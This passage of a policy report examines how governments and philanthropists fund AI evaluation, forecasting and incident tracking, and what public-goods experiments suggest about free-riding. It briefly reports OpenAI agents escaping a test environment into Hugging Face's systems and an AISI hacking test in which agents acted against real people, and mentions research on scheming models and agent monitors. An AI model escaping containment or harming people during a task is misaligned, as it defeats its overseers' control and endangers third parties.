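The Associated Press reports that critics of these changes fear the White House could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry, or let politics influence decisions about cyberattacks and bioweapons. It also reports that others think a centre closer to the president could become more prominent and perhaps receive more money.

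Both could be true, since a government can give a testing body a larger budget and less freedom. ABC News cites no case in which officials changed a finding, so interference is so far only a possibility. The hope of more money is also untested, because the administration made its request in April, months before the planned transfer of staff, and Congress has not acted on it. The only clear loss to the public so far is the end of publication. The centre's tax-funded work used to be a public good, but now only the government and perhaps the developers can use it.

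### Europe, smaller institutes and shared bodies

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, so most of its staff costs fall within the Commission's general budget. The Commission has said the office has more than 125 staff, but many work on regulation or on promoting AI. A 2025 tender gives a better idea of what the office pays for anticipatory work. It offered contractors up to €9.08 million to help assess dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The EU's AI Act also lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, a legal power that AISI lacks.

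Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, or about US$7 million a year. Singapore made its Digital Trust Centre its AI safety institute. It had founded the centre in 2022 with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology in general.

| Body | Official figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Britain | £60 million a year to 2029/30 | Tests, research, advice and grants |
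| CAISSI, United States | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | The centre alone, without NIST's other AI work |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | The whole institute |
| Digital Trust Centre, Singapore | S$50 million at its founding | A centre with wider aims that later became the safety institute |
| European AI Office | Up to €9.08 million | One tender for outside help, without staff |

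These figures cover different kinds of work, so they can't be ranked precisely. Britain's includes grants for mitigation, and the American one excludes most of NIST's AI research. If the American figure is instead NIST's $55 million for all its AI work, the British budget is about one and a half times as large, not eight times.

States also support a shared monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which uses software to find and sort news reports. It is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. The OECD's core budget comes from compulsory dues, which depend largely on the size of each member's economy, and it also accepts voluntary contributions for particular projects. Compulsory dues partly prevent free-riding, because a member cannot stop paying for one activity in the expectation that others will cover it. The monitor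 can cover thousands of public incidents cheaply, but its main weakness is that it relies on the press, so it misses close calls that no journalist has heard about.

The *International AI Safety Report* depends heavily on Britain, which provides its secretariat within AISI. Some 30 countries and several international organisations nominate expert advisers. Anyone can read the report for free. It is a best-effort good, meaning that one good review can serve everyone, so most governments have little reason to pay for another.

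### Free-riding between states

When AISI publishes a test, officials in Canada, Kenya or Japan can read it without paying for it. Even the company that made Kimi K3 received two governments' assessment of its model for free. States therefore have the same reason to underspend as the developers in the worked example.

Relative to the size of its economy, Britain spends about 60 times as much on its institute as the United States spends on CAISI. The theory would lead us to expect the United States to pay and Britain to free-ride. In the example above, the payer with the most to gain ends up paying for everything, and the United States has most of the leading developers and an economy about eight times the size of Britain's.

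One explanation is that the United States free-rides on British tests. Another is that it pays for testing elsewhere, including through intelligence agencies whose budgets are secret. Britain may also be buying private benefits as well as a public good. British ministers have less power over American companies than American officials do, and may need an expert institute to give those companies a reason to talk to them. Only Britain gets the early warnings and influence from AISI's work, even if everyone can read its reports later. This would explain why a middle-sized country pays so much, and suggests that Britain would pay less if it lost its early access to new models.

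If a dozen countries with small institutes each build their own test of hacking ability, they will mostly repeat one another's work, and none of their tests will match the best. With about US$7 million a year, Canada would probably add more by testing what others neglect, such as how models behave in French or in Indigenous languages. As in horizon scanning, though, some repetition is useful. If CAISSI and AISI each had an independent 60 percent chance of finding a serious flaw in a new model, there would be an 84 percent chance that at least one of them would find it.

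### Washington's request to test first

Two institutes can check the same model before release only if both have access to it. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

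Anthropic's conduct is also consistent with the report. It had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain American organisations while it worked with the government to widen access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Given the evidence from an American official and a British official, and the fact that AISI did not receive the model, the request almost certainly happened.

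The evidence that the US administration has since reversed its decision is weaker. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that it had done so and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of that report, but neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had replied to Reuters' questions. Developers may therefore be free to share their models again, though they are not obliged to.

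The administration said it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. That is a serious argument if a model can find weaknesses in software, because every additional organisation with access could leak the model or its findings. The official who spoke to Politico also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies", which would apply to a harmless model too.

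Testing in sequence need not reduce safety. In the example with two institutes, the chance of finding the flaw is still 84 percent if AISI also tests the model before release. But if each institute needs two weeks, testing in sequence takes four weeks instead of two, and a developer racing its competitors may release the model after the first test, which lowers the chance to 60 percent.

The episode also shows that a state can block the production of a public good, in this case published test results, by denying access to an unreleased model. Stan notes that Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but that funding was not enough to get a test of Mythos 5.1. Other governments that rely on British tests would also have lost their early warning, without having any say.

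### What a budget figure leaves out

An institute's budget is a poor guide to how much work it produces or how good that work is. CAISSI's $10 million ceiling stayed the same after it stopped publishing reports. AISI is much better funded than its counterparts, yet it ran the hacking test in which AI agents took action against real people. The budget tables also don't show how many models AISI tested, how long it had with each one, or whether any developer changed anything as a result. A government could publish those facts without revealing how any test works.

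The published figures also omit some public spending. In June 2026, an executive order set up classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), government agencies develop a secret benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed its threshold. The government then asks the developers of those models to provide them voluntarily for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. CAISI's $10 million therefore understates what the United States spends on testing, and because the NSA's budget is secret, outsiders cannot calculate by how much.

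The Federation objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The Federation considers the added time and expense manageable because the centres already have the staff and secure buildings. However, the benchmark would remain classified, so hospitals and power companies that are not among the selected partners would still have to wait for whatever the government chose to tell them.

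## Grant records: what philanthropy pays for evaluators, forecasters and incident databases

Philanthropists can pay for work that no company wants to buy and no government has budgeted for. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by the grant-making platform Manifund, lists about $570 million of giving to AI safety in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice, because funds also give to one another. Much of the giving pays for mitigation, training and policy work, so donors spend far less than these totals on anticipating risks.

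### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of this work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (mostly recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it plans to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. Commitments often cover several years, so the grantees will not spend $1 billion in 2026.

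Coefficient's public database gives different totals. For 2025, Manifund found $324 million listed for the main AI fund and $85 million for a second fund that covers catastrophic risks. For 2026, the database lists only $287 million for the two funds combined, partly because it leaves out a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The second fund's total for 2025 fell by $12 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

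The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, publishes nearly every recipient and amount. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.3 million, of which about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). But $9.7 million of the total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give.

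The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has the weakest grant record for its size. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November it had not published the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money will pay for testing models.

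| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What its public record lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion, on current plans | Some of its largest grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | More than $130 million in preparation in June | Recipients |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $200 million (estimate) | Totals for most of its funds |
| SFF | $34.3 million | $63.1 million in its main round | Little, but it revises the figures |
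| Macroscopic | About $30 million | Up to $100 million | A separate figure for AI in 2026 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | About $100 million planned | Yearly totals |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | About $20 million (estimate) | Recipients for 2026 |
| Founders Pledge | No figure | $1.2 million in the first half | Grants since June |

Most of these figures come from the funders, and Manifund supplied the estimates. Longview mainly advises rich donors, Astralis pools money from more than a dozen of them, and Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit.

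Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that philanthropy should fund "public goods before the government is ready to regulate", and that regulators could later hire the experts philanthropy had trained. This is close to what the theory recommends, since a grant adds most where nobody else would pay.

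### Evaluators

METR's 2024 tax filing, on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows that it spent $8.2 million and took in $13.6 million. Donations made up 99.7 percent of that income, and none of it came from selling services. Half the budget went to salaries. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it has to compete with AI companies for staff who understand the latest safety research. The $5.4 million left over would have covered about eight more months at that year's rate of spending.

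METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund ambitious plans. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says the money would pay for methods of testing how well AI systems act on their own, and for helping companies and governments run the tests. METR's other backers now include several foundations, individual donors and AISI. METR also has a small paid contract with the European AI Office. Coefficient is not on METR's list of supporters, but the list is incomplete.

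FAR.AI is a nonprofit that tests models and does other safety research. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) credits five principal supporters and describes the funding as diversified. But Longterm Wiki (2026), a secondary database of grant records, lists a single Coefficient grant to FAR.AI of $28.7 million over three years. If that entry is accurate, one donor supplied about nine-tenths of the money. FAR.AI is also using the funds for fellowships, workshops and a policy team, so only part of the roughly $10 million a year from that grant can go to evaluation.

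Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, relies less on philanthropy than it used to. Its earlier general support from donors included $2.2 million from Open Philanthropy, recorded in *Apollo Research General Support*. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and raised money from investors. Apollo Research (2026) expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. Philanthropy still pays for some of its research and governance work.

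Apollo Research's product, Watcher, lets companies monitor and block the actions of AI agents that write code. Because the customer gets most of the benefit, Watcher is much easier to sell than a public test. Evaluation has become the second priority of Apollo's research on scheming. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives a scientific reason for this, which is that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. Even so, investors chose to pay for the part of Apollo's work that customers will buy, as the theory would predict.

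Some philanthropic money goes to tests that governments need. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants, three of which, totaling $763,000, were for evaluation. FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000, both to help the European AI Office test whether models manipulate people. The office was about to gain enforcement powers and lacked the capacity to build the tests itself. The grants may have been the quickest way to get the tests built, but they also cover a cost that the European Commission could have paid.

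The third evaluation grant, of just $63,000, went to the EvalEval Coalition and will pay for a public dashboard of test results. The coalition has designed a common format for these results so that researchers can compare scores from different laboratories, and CAISI has adopted it. Supplying a common format costs little, both for test results and for incident reports.

Tallinn is also trying to get developers to inspect one another. According to Manifund, SFF offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting supervised inspections between frontier laboratories to check for security risks before a model is released. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million and will contribute up to $5 million more if other donors also give. A prize costs its donors little until someone wins it, but developers must agree to let competitors inspect them.

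### Forecasters

Epoch AI collects data on the growth of AI, builds benchmarks and projects trends. Coefficient has renewed its support with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four years, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. Epoch AI received $22.7 million in October 2026, presumably the first year's instalment, since it is a third of the total. That payment is more than twice CAISI's $10 million ceiling for fiscal 2026.

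Epoch AI's *Funders* names donors of $70,000 or more. The donations with stated amounts total about $50 million since 2022, 96 percent of it from Coefficient. Epoch AI also earns money from clients, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the European AI Office, the British science department and investment firms such as Bridgewater. It does not disclose how much they paid.

Other forecasters have received much smaller grants. In SFF's 2025 round, the AI Futures Project received the largest grant, just over $2 million, including a $500,000 matching pledge. Metaculus, a website where people make and score predictions, received $750,000. Open Philanthropy's grant for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was about half a million dollars a year. Each group may have other income, so its budget may be larger than these sums.

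Whether forecasting or evaluation gets more money depends largely on whether Epoch AI counts as a forecaster. Without it, the three forecasting grants come to about $3.3 million a year, against roughly $18 million a year for evaluation, which combines METR's 2024 spending with Coefficient's support for FAR.AI. Including Epoch AI raises the forecasting total to about $26 million. Epoch AI does both kinds of work, and a good test often supplies the data for a forecast. For example, according to METR's *Why donate?*, METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete have become central to forecasts of when AI will transform society.

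### Incident databases and horizon scanners

Investigating a single serious incident is expensive, and in 2026 donors helped pay for one such investigation. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the breach. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The $36m grant came from Coefficient, which has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

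Berger said that this kind of organisation would clearly not exist without philanthropy. As Redwood's funder he has an interest in saying so, but the size of the grants makes his claim plausible. Donors also subsidised an inquiry into OpenAI's own accident. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, so OpenAI got METR's researchers' time for free, although it had good reason to pay for an investigation itself.

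Databases of everyday incidents are much harder to find in the grant lists. None appears in SFF's 2025 list, Founders Pledge's five grants or the 11 awards that the AI Safety Fund announced. The closest grant on SFF's list is $251,000 for OAISIS, a project for whistleblowers, who may know of near-misses that no outsider saw. The table sorts SFF's clearest anticipatory grants by activity.

| Activity | Recipients counted | Amount | Share of SFF's 2025 total |
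|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | FAR.AI, METR, Palisade Research, SecureBio | $3.4 million | 10% |
| Forecasting | AI Futures Project, Metaculus | $2.8 million | 8% |
| Horizon scanning | Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Millennium Project | $0.6 million | 2% |
| Incident tracking | None named | None | 0% |

This sorting is rough because all the grants are for general support, so the recipients can spend them on other things, and because some organisations outside the table probably do a little anticipatory work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for example, is a British think tank that also advises officials on policy. The Millennium Project, a network for research on the future, received $15,950, the smallest grant on the list.

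Donors also fund horizon scanning under other names. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, gave Epoch AI $165,000 in two grants to track AI models for biology, and the AI Futures Project writes scenarios as well as forecasts. The evidence that incident databases get the least money is therefore stronger than the evidence about horizon scanning, though it comes from only a few funders. A small budget may also achieve more for an incident database than for an evaluator. Governments pay for the OECD's monitor, and software can sort press reports cheaply, whereas an evaluator has to hire people whom AI companies also want.

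Evaluation had a larger share of at least one funder's money two years ago. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* reports that 68 percent of Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on AI safety, which totaled about $50 million, went to evaluation and benchmarking. The percentage seems to come from an analysis of $28 million in technical grants, in which case the amount would be $19 million, not $34 million. Either amount is a small part of the $168 million that Coefficient now reports for that year in a broader category.

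The best clue for 2026 is four AI grants, worth about $308 million in total, that Coefficient describes in its September update. Only Epoch AI's $68 million, or 22 percent, is mainly for anticipatory work. Most of the rest will pay for research on aligning and controlling AI systems. Coefficient chose these grants as examples of its ambition, so they may not be typical, but they suggest that evaluation's share of funding has fallen even if the amount has not.

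### When a donor leaves

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 percent of the giving that Manifund lists for 2025. Some of that money comes from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from other donors, about a fifth of its giving to all causes. But Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's 2026 main round, and he is backing Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses a method like SFF's. A nonprofit with grants from Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons could still depend on Moskovitz for most of its funding.

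Epoch AI depends heavily on Coefficient. If Coefficient stopped paying, all the donations of known size that Epoch AI has listed from other donors would cover about five weeks at the new rate of $22.7 million a year. Income from clients would help, but clients pay for the work they want, and nobody has an obvious commercial reason to fund free public data.

A sudden loss of this kind happened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, stopped paying its grantees. The fund had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks. Other donors could replace some of the money. The rounds in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to $18 million for 2022 and $42 million for 2023 ($33 million without grants organised by another programme). This looks like crowding out in reverse, with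 one donor giving more because another had gone. But interest in AI was also rising fast in 2023, so Tallinn might have given more anyway.

Funds can also shrink before they close. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, according to its public records. It closed in August 2026 and left most of its remaining money to existing applicants and about $0.9 million to a successor. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that large grants to established organisations depend on someone having made small first grants years earlier. If so, the harm from closing such a fund may appear only years later, when there are fewer established organisations to support.

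BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has partly filled the gap. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000, almost all of them that year. But BlueDot itself has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient, so it relies on the same donor.

More donors would help less if they all relied on the same advisers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient, says that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A recruitment post may exaggerate the job's importance, but Coefficient says elsewhere that staff time is its main constraint. A typical grant there now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator. This speeds up grants but also gives a few people, blind spots included, a large influence on which risks get studied.

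The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends more money for organisations than Tallinn was providing, so that other donors can contribute. The list is a public good, since donors can use it without paying for the vetting. If they do, the organisations would be less exposed to one donor leaving, but their funding would still depend on the same advisers, who could be wrong.

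### Money from AI companies and their shareholders

The next large donors will probably be people with shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could together have $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10 percent of that a year, or $37 billion, 1 percent of each year's giving would be more than Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Anthropic has since gone public, but nobody yet knows how much its shareholders will give or which causes they will fund.

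TNW objects that money for scrutinising AI would then rise and fall with the value of the companies under scrutiny. If AI shares fell by half, giving in Ransohoff's model would fall to about $18 billion a year, possibly just when companies short of cash were cutting their own testing. Although a crash might also slow the development of new models, which could reduce the need for testing, models already in use would still need monitoring. Evaluators that had hired staff during the boom would have to lay them off. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* similarly complains that the two largest funders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give, now depend on the same volatile source.

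The other worry is that a donor whose fortune depends on a developer may be reluctant to fund a test that could delay the developer's next product. The OpenAI Foundation has this conflict most directly, because it lists model safety among its interests and owns part of OpenAI, whose models need testing. The conflict may not change any of its decisions, but outsiders cannot check whether it avoids funding OpenAI's critics because it has not published its AI grants.

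When Coefficient invests in for-profit AI companies, it and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they do not profit from policies they fund. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects such investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Giving the shares away removes one motive for favouring those companies. But the policy does not cover shares that Coefficient's other donors own, and Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Berger rejects the idea that it is "the Anthropic Foundation".

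Epoch AI, by contrast, invests some of its reserves in AI and chip companies, and says that any gains would give it more money in the situations where its work matters most. This hedge makes sense because an AI boom would raise both the value of the shares and the cost of tracking the industry. But it works badly if AI shares fall at the same time as donors cut their grants. It also gives Epoch AI, which publishes influential AI data, a small financial stake in how investors interpret that data, though it has disclosed the investments.

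Selling services to developers creates a more familiar conflict of interest, because an evaluator that upsets a client may lose the next contract. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should earn a fair market price, as assessors in established industries do. It refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it tests, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules address obvious bribes but do less about the hope of repeat business, which isn't written into any contract.

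Epoch AI also takes money from developers, and says it considers whether it will have full editorial control when choosing projects. It tries to charge at least as much as commercial consultants so that donors do not subsidise companies such as OpenAI and Google, and it puts any profit into its public research. If this works, developers help pay for a public good that they would not have funded directly. Readers can see who the clients are, but they cannot tell how much income Epoch AI would lose if one of them left.

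METR refuses payment from AI companies, donations from frontier developers' employees, and gifts made at those employees' direction. It therefore depends on other donors to fund salaries that can compete with those at the companies it assesses. It still uses extensive free access to the developers' models. A developer could withdraw that access after a critical report, much as a client could cancel a contract, so refusing money reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

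Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AVERI in January 2026 to push for outside audits of frontier developers. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), AVERI is also working on standards for those audits. Shared standards would let readers judge an evaluator's methods regardless of who paid for the work, but a single auditor has little reason to fund standards that its competitors could also use.

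Having many donors protects an evaluator only if their interests differ. Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first large funding round named Tallinn as the lead investor. The other investors included Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and co-founder of Schmidt Sciences. The announcement does not show what they own today. But Coefficient, SFF and Schmidt Sciences are three of FAR.AI's five principal supporters, and a fourth is the AI Safety Fund, to which Anthropic contributed.

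## Experiments on free-riding and on who pays the inspector

Accounts, budgets and grant lists record who pays for anticipatory work now, but they cannot show what would change if someone else paid, because funders differ in many other ways. An experiment can show this by changing a rule for some people and not others. The most useful experiments involved students and factories, so their results must be adapted somewhat before they apply to AI developers.

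### Contributions with and without punishment

Economists usually study free-riding in the laboratory with a voluntary contribution game. Fehr and Gächter (1999) ran one with 112 students in groups of four for *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, including any who had put in nothing, so it was worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. If all four gave everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens. If three gave everything and one gave nothing, the free-rider ended with 44 and the others with 24.

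A purely selfish player would give nothing, but most people start out more generous. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 such experiments in which players gave 40 to 60 percent of their tokens in the early rounds. By the last round, 73 percent of the 1,042 players gave nothing, probably because many people cooperate only while others do, so a few free-riders gradually lead the rest to give less.

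In half the rounds, Fehr and Gächter let the students see what each group member had given and pay to reduce one another's income. One punishment point cost the punisher one token and removed a tenth of the target's income for that round. Ten points cost 30 tokens and removed all of it. Contributions rose steeply, even though punishers got no money back. If the players had all been selfish, none of them would have punished anyone, and contributions would have stayed the same.

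| Groups | Average contribution in the final round, without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New partners every round | 1.9 of 20 tokens | 12.3 |
| Same partners throughout | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In groups where the same four people stayed together and could punish each other, 82.5 percent of students gave all 20 tokens in the final round. A student in these groups who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two-thirds of that round's income. The averages in the table leave out the losses from punishment, which takes tokens from both the punisher and the punished.

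The frontier developers resemble a small group whose members keep meeting, the setting in which punishment worked best. But the students could see what each member had given, while AI developers cannot see what their rivals spend on testing and so may not know whom to punish. They also have fewer ways to punish. They could shut a free-rider out of shared tests and incident reports, which would turn these into a club good, but an agreement among competitors to exclude another might break antitrust law. Fehr and Gächter think anger drove much of the punishment, and anger probably has less influence on a company's budget.

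The game also has no outsiders, so full cooperation among the four players is the best possible result. In the worked example with five developers, punishment could raise spending to at most the $40 million the developers would choose together, not to the efficient $100 million.

### How much private giving a compulsory contribution displaces

In theory, public money displaces private money dollar for dollar as long as private payers are still contributing. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) tested this with 108 economics students in groups of three. Each student had seven tokens a round. Given the payoffs, selfish players would settle on giving three tokens each and earn 61 cents apiece. If all three gave six, each would earn $1.09.

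Other groups played the same game with a tax of two tokens per student, which went into the common fund. The students decided what to do with the rest. Because the tax went into the same fund as voluntary contributions, the theory predicted that voluntary giving would fall by two tokens, from three to one, leaving the total unchanged.

Voluntary giving fell by 1.43 tokens, from 2.78 to 1.35, which offset 71.5 percent of the two-token tax. The offset rose to 84 percent in each group's last round together, when players could no longer hope to encourage one another. Andreoni also changed the layout of the payoff tables to check whether it had affected the students' choices, and contributions hardly changed. One possible explanation for the incomplete offset is that the tax reassured generous players that everyone else would give at least two tokens.

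Later experiments found more crowding out. *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis* (Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, 2004) repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* tested two sizes of compulsory contribution. Its results were consistent with complete crowding out in two of three comparisons, and the exception was the one most like Andreoni's design. By contrast, the studies of real donations that Andreoni cites put crowding out at 5 to 28 percent.

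Suppose a government gives $10 million for testing that developers already pay for. If crowding out is complete, the grant adds nothing to total spending. At the rate in Andreoni's laboratory experiment it adds about $2.9 million, and at the rates for real donations it adds $7.2 million to $9.5 million. This range is too wide to help much in planning a budget. Companies may respond more like Andreoni's subjects than like charitable donors, because a finance department can notice a grant and cut the company's testing budget by the same amount, but that is a guess. Developers could settle how much crowding out occurs by publishing what they spent on testing before and after a grant.

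### Catastrophes with an uncertain threshold

Forecasting and evaluation are supposed to locate dangers before anyone runs into them. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) studied how much knowing where a danger lies helps a group cooperate. They had 500 students play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each of the ten players 5 cents. But if the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, every player lost €15.

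Some groups knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay in a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely. The cheap chips totalled only 100, so a group needed expensive ones to be safe.

Whether a selfish player gains by holding back a chip depends on the width of the range. Suppose the threshold is between 140 and 160 and the group is about to buy 160 chips, which is certain to be enough. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up 5 cents of benefit, a net gain of 95 cents. Holding back also raises the chance of catastrophe by one in 20, which costs the player 75 cents on average, so the player still comes out ahead. If the range is 145 to 155 and the group is about to buy 155 chips, holding one back raises the chance by one in ten. The average cost is then €1.50, so the player loses by holding back. Holding back is profitable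 only if the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

| Threshold | Average cost to a player of holding back one chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
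| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None, though one group slightly reduced its risk | 18% |

Groups failed to cooperate when the threshold was very uncertain, even though everyone would have earned more by cooperating. With a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, each player would have taken home €30 if all ten had bought every chip they could, and €16 if nobody had bought any. Uncertainty about the damage is less harmful. In an earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups that knew the threshold cooperated even when they did not know how much damage crossing it would cause.

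In these games, the players' information never changed. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested a warning that arrives halfway through. The 240 participants played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each started with $40 and could pay up to $4 a round into a common account. If the account ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90 percent of their remaining money. In three of the four versions, players at first knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. In two of those three, a surprise message before the sixth round narrowed the range.

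| What players knew about the threshold | Average total contribution | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | $124 | 61% |

Only the precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The rise from 42 to 61 percent in the chance of avoiding catastrophe was not statistically significant, perhaps because each version had only ten groups. Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups contributed the $132 needed to be completely safe. The average group was about $8 short, or little more than a dollar per player.

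These results suggest that better warnings may do nothing for cooperation until they are quite precise, and then help a great deal. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 saved no groups, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 saved several. A foundation that paid for a modest improvement in AI forecasts might therefore see no change in what developers did and wrongly conclude that forecasting was useless. It would then have less reason to pay for the next improvement, even though that one might change their behavior.

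Barrett and Dannenberg's model predicts that groups can cooperate on a less precise warning when they have more to lose. If the loss in the game were €30 instead of €15, the widest range at which groups should be able to cooperate would grow from 15.8 chips to 31.6, so groups facing a range of 140 to 160 should be able to cooperate. AI developers that expected a catastrophe to ruin them might therefore cooperate under much wider uncertainty than these students did. The experiment used only one size of loss, so it did not test this prediction.

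The students also had advantages that AI developers lack. They knew that a threshold existed and what the odds were, they all saw the same figures, and no one was rewarded for going faster. Developers disagree about whether such a threshold exists. A company that finds a warning sign and keeps it private does nothing to help others coordinate, which is a reason to publish at least the conclusion. Barrett and Dannenberg add that real warnings can be false or come too late. Early warning is worth having even when cooperation fails, because hospitals and power companies can use it to protect themselves.

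### The Gujarat audit trial

A warning also has to be accurate, and its accuracy may depend on who hires the people who give it. The best evidence comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

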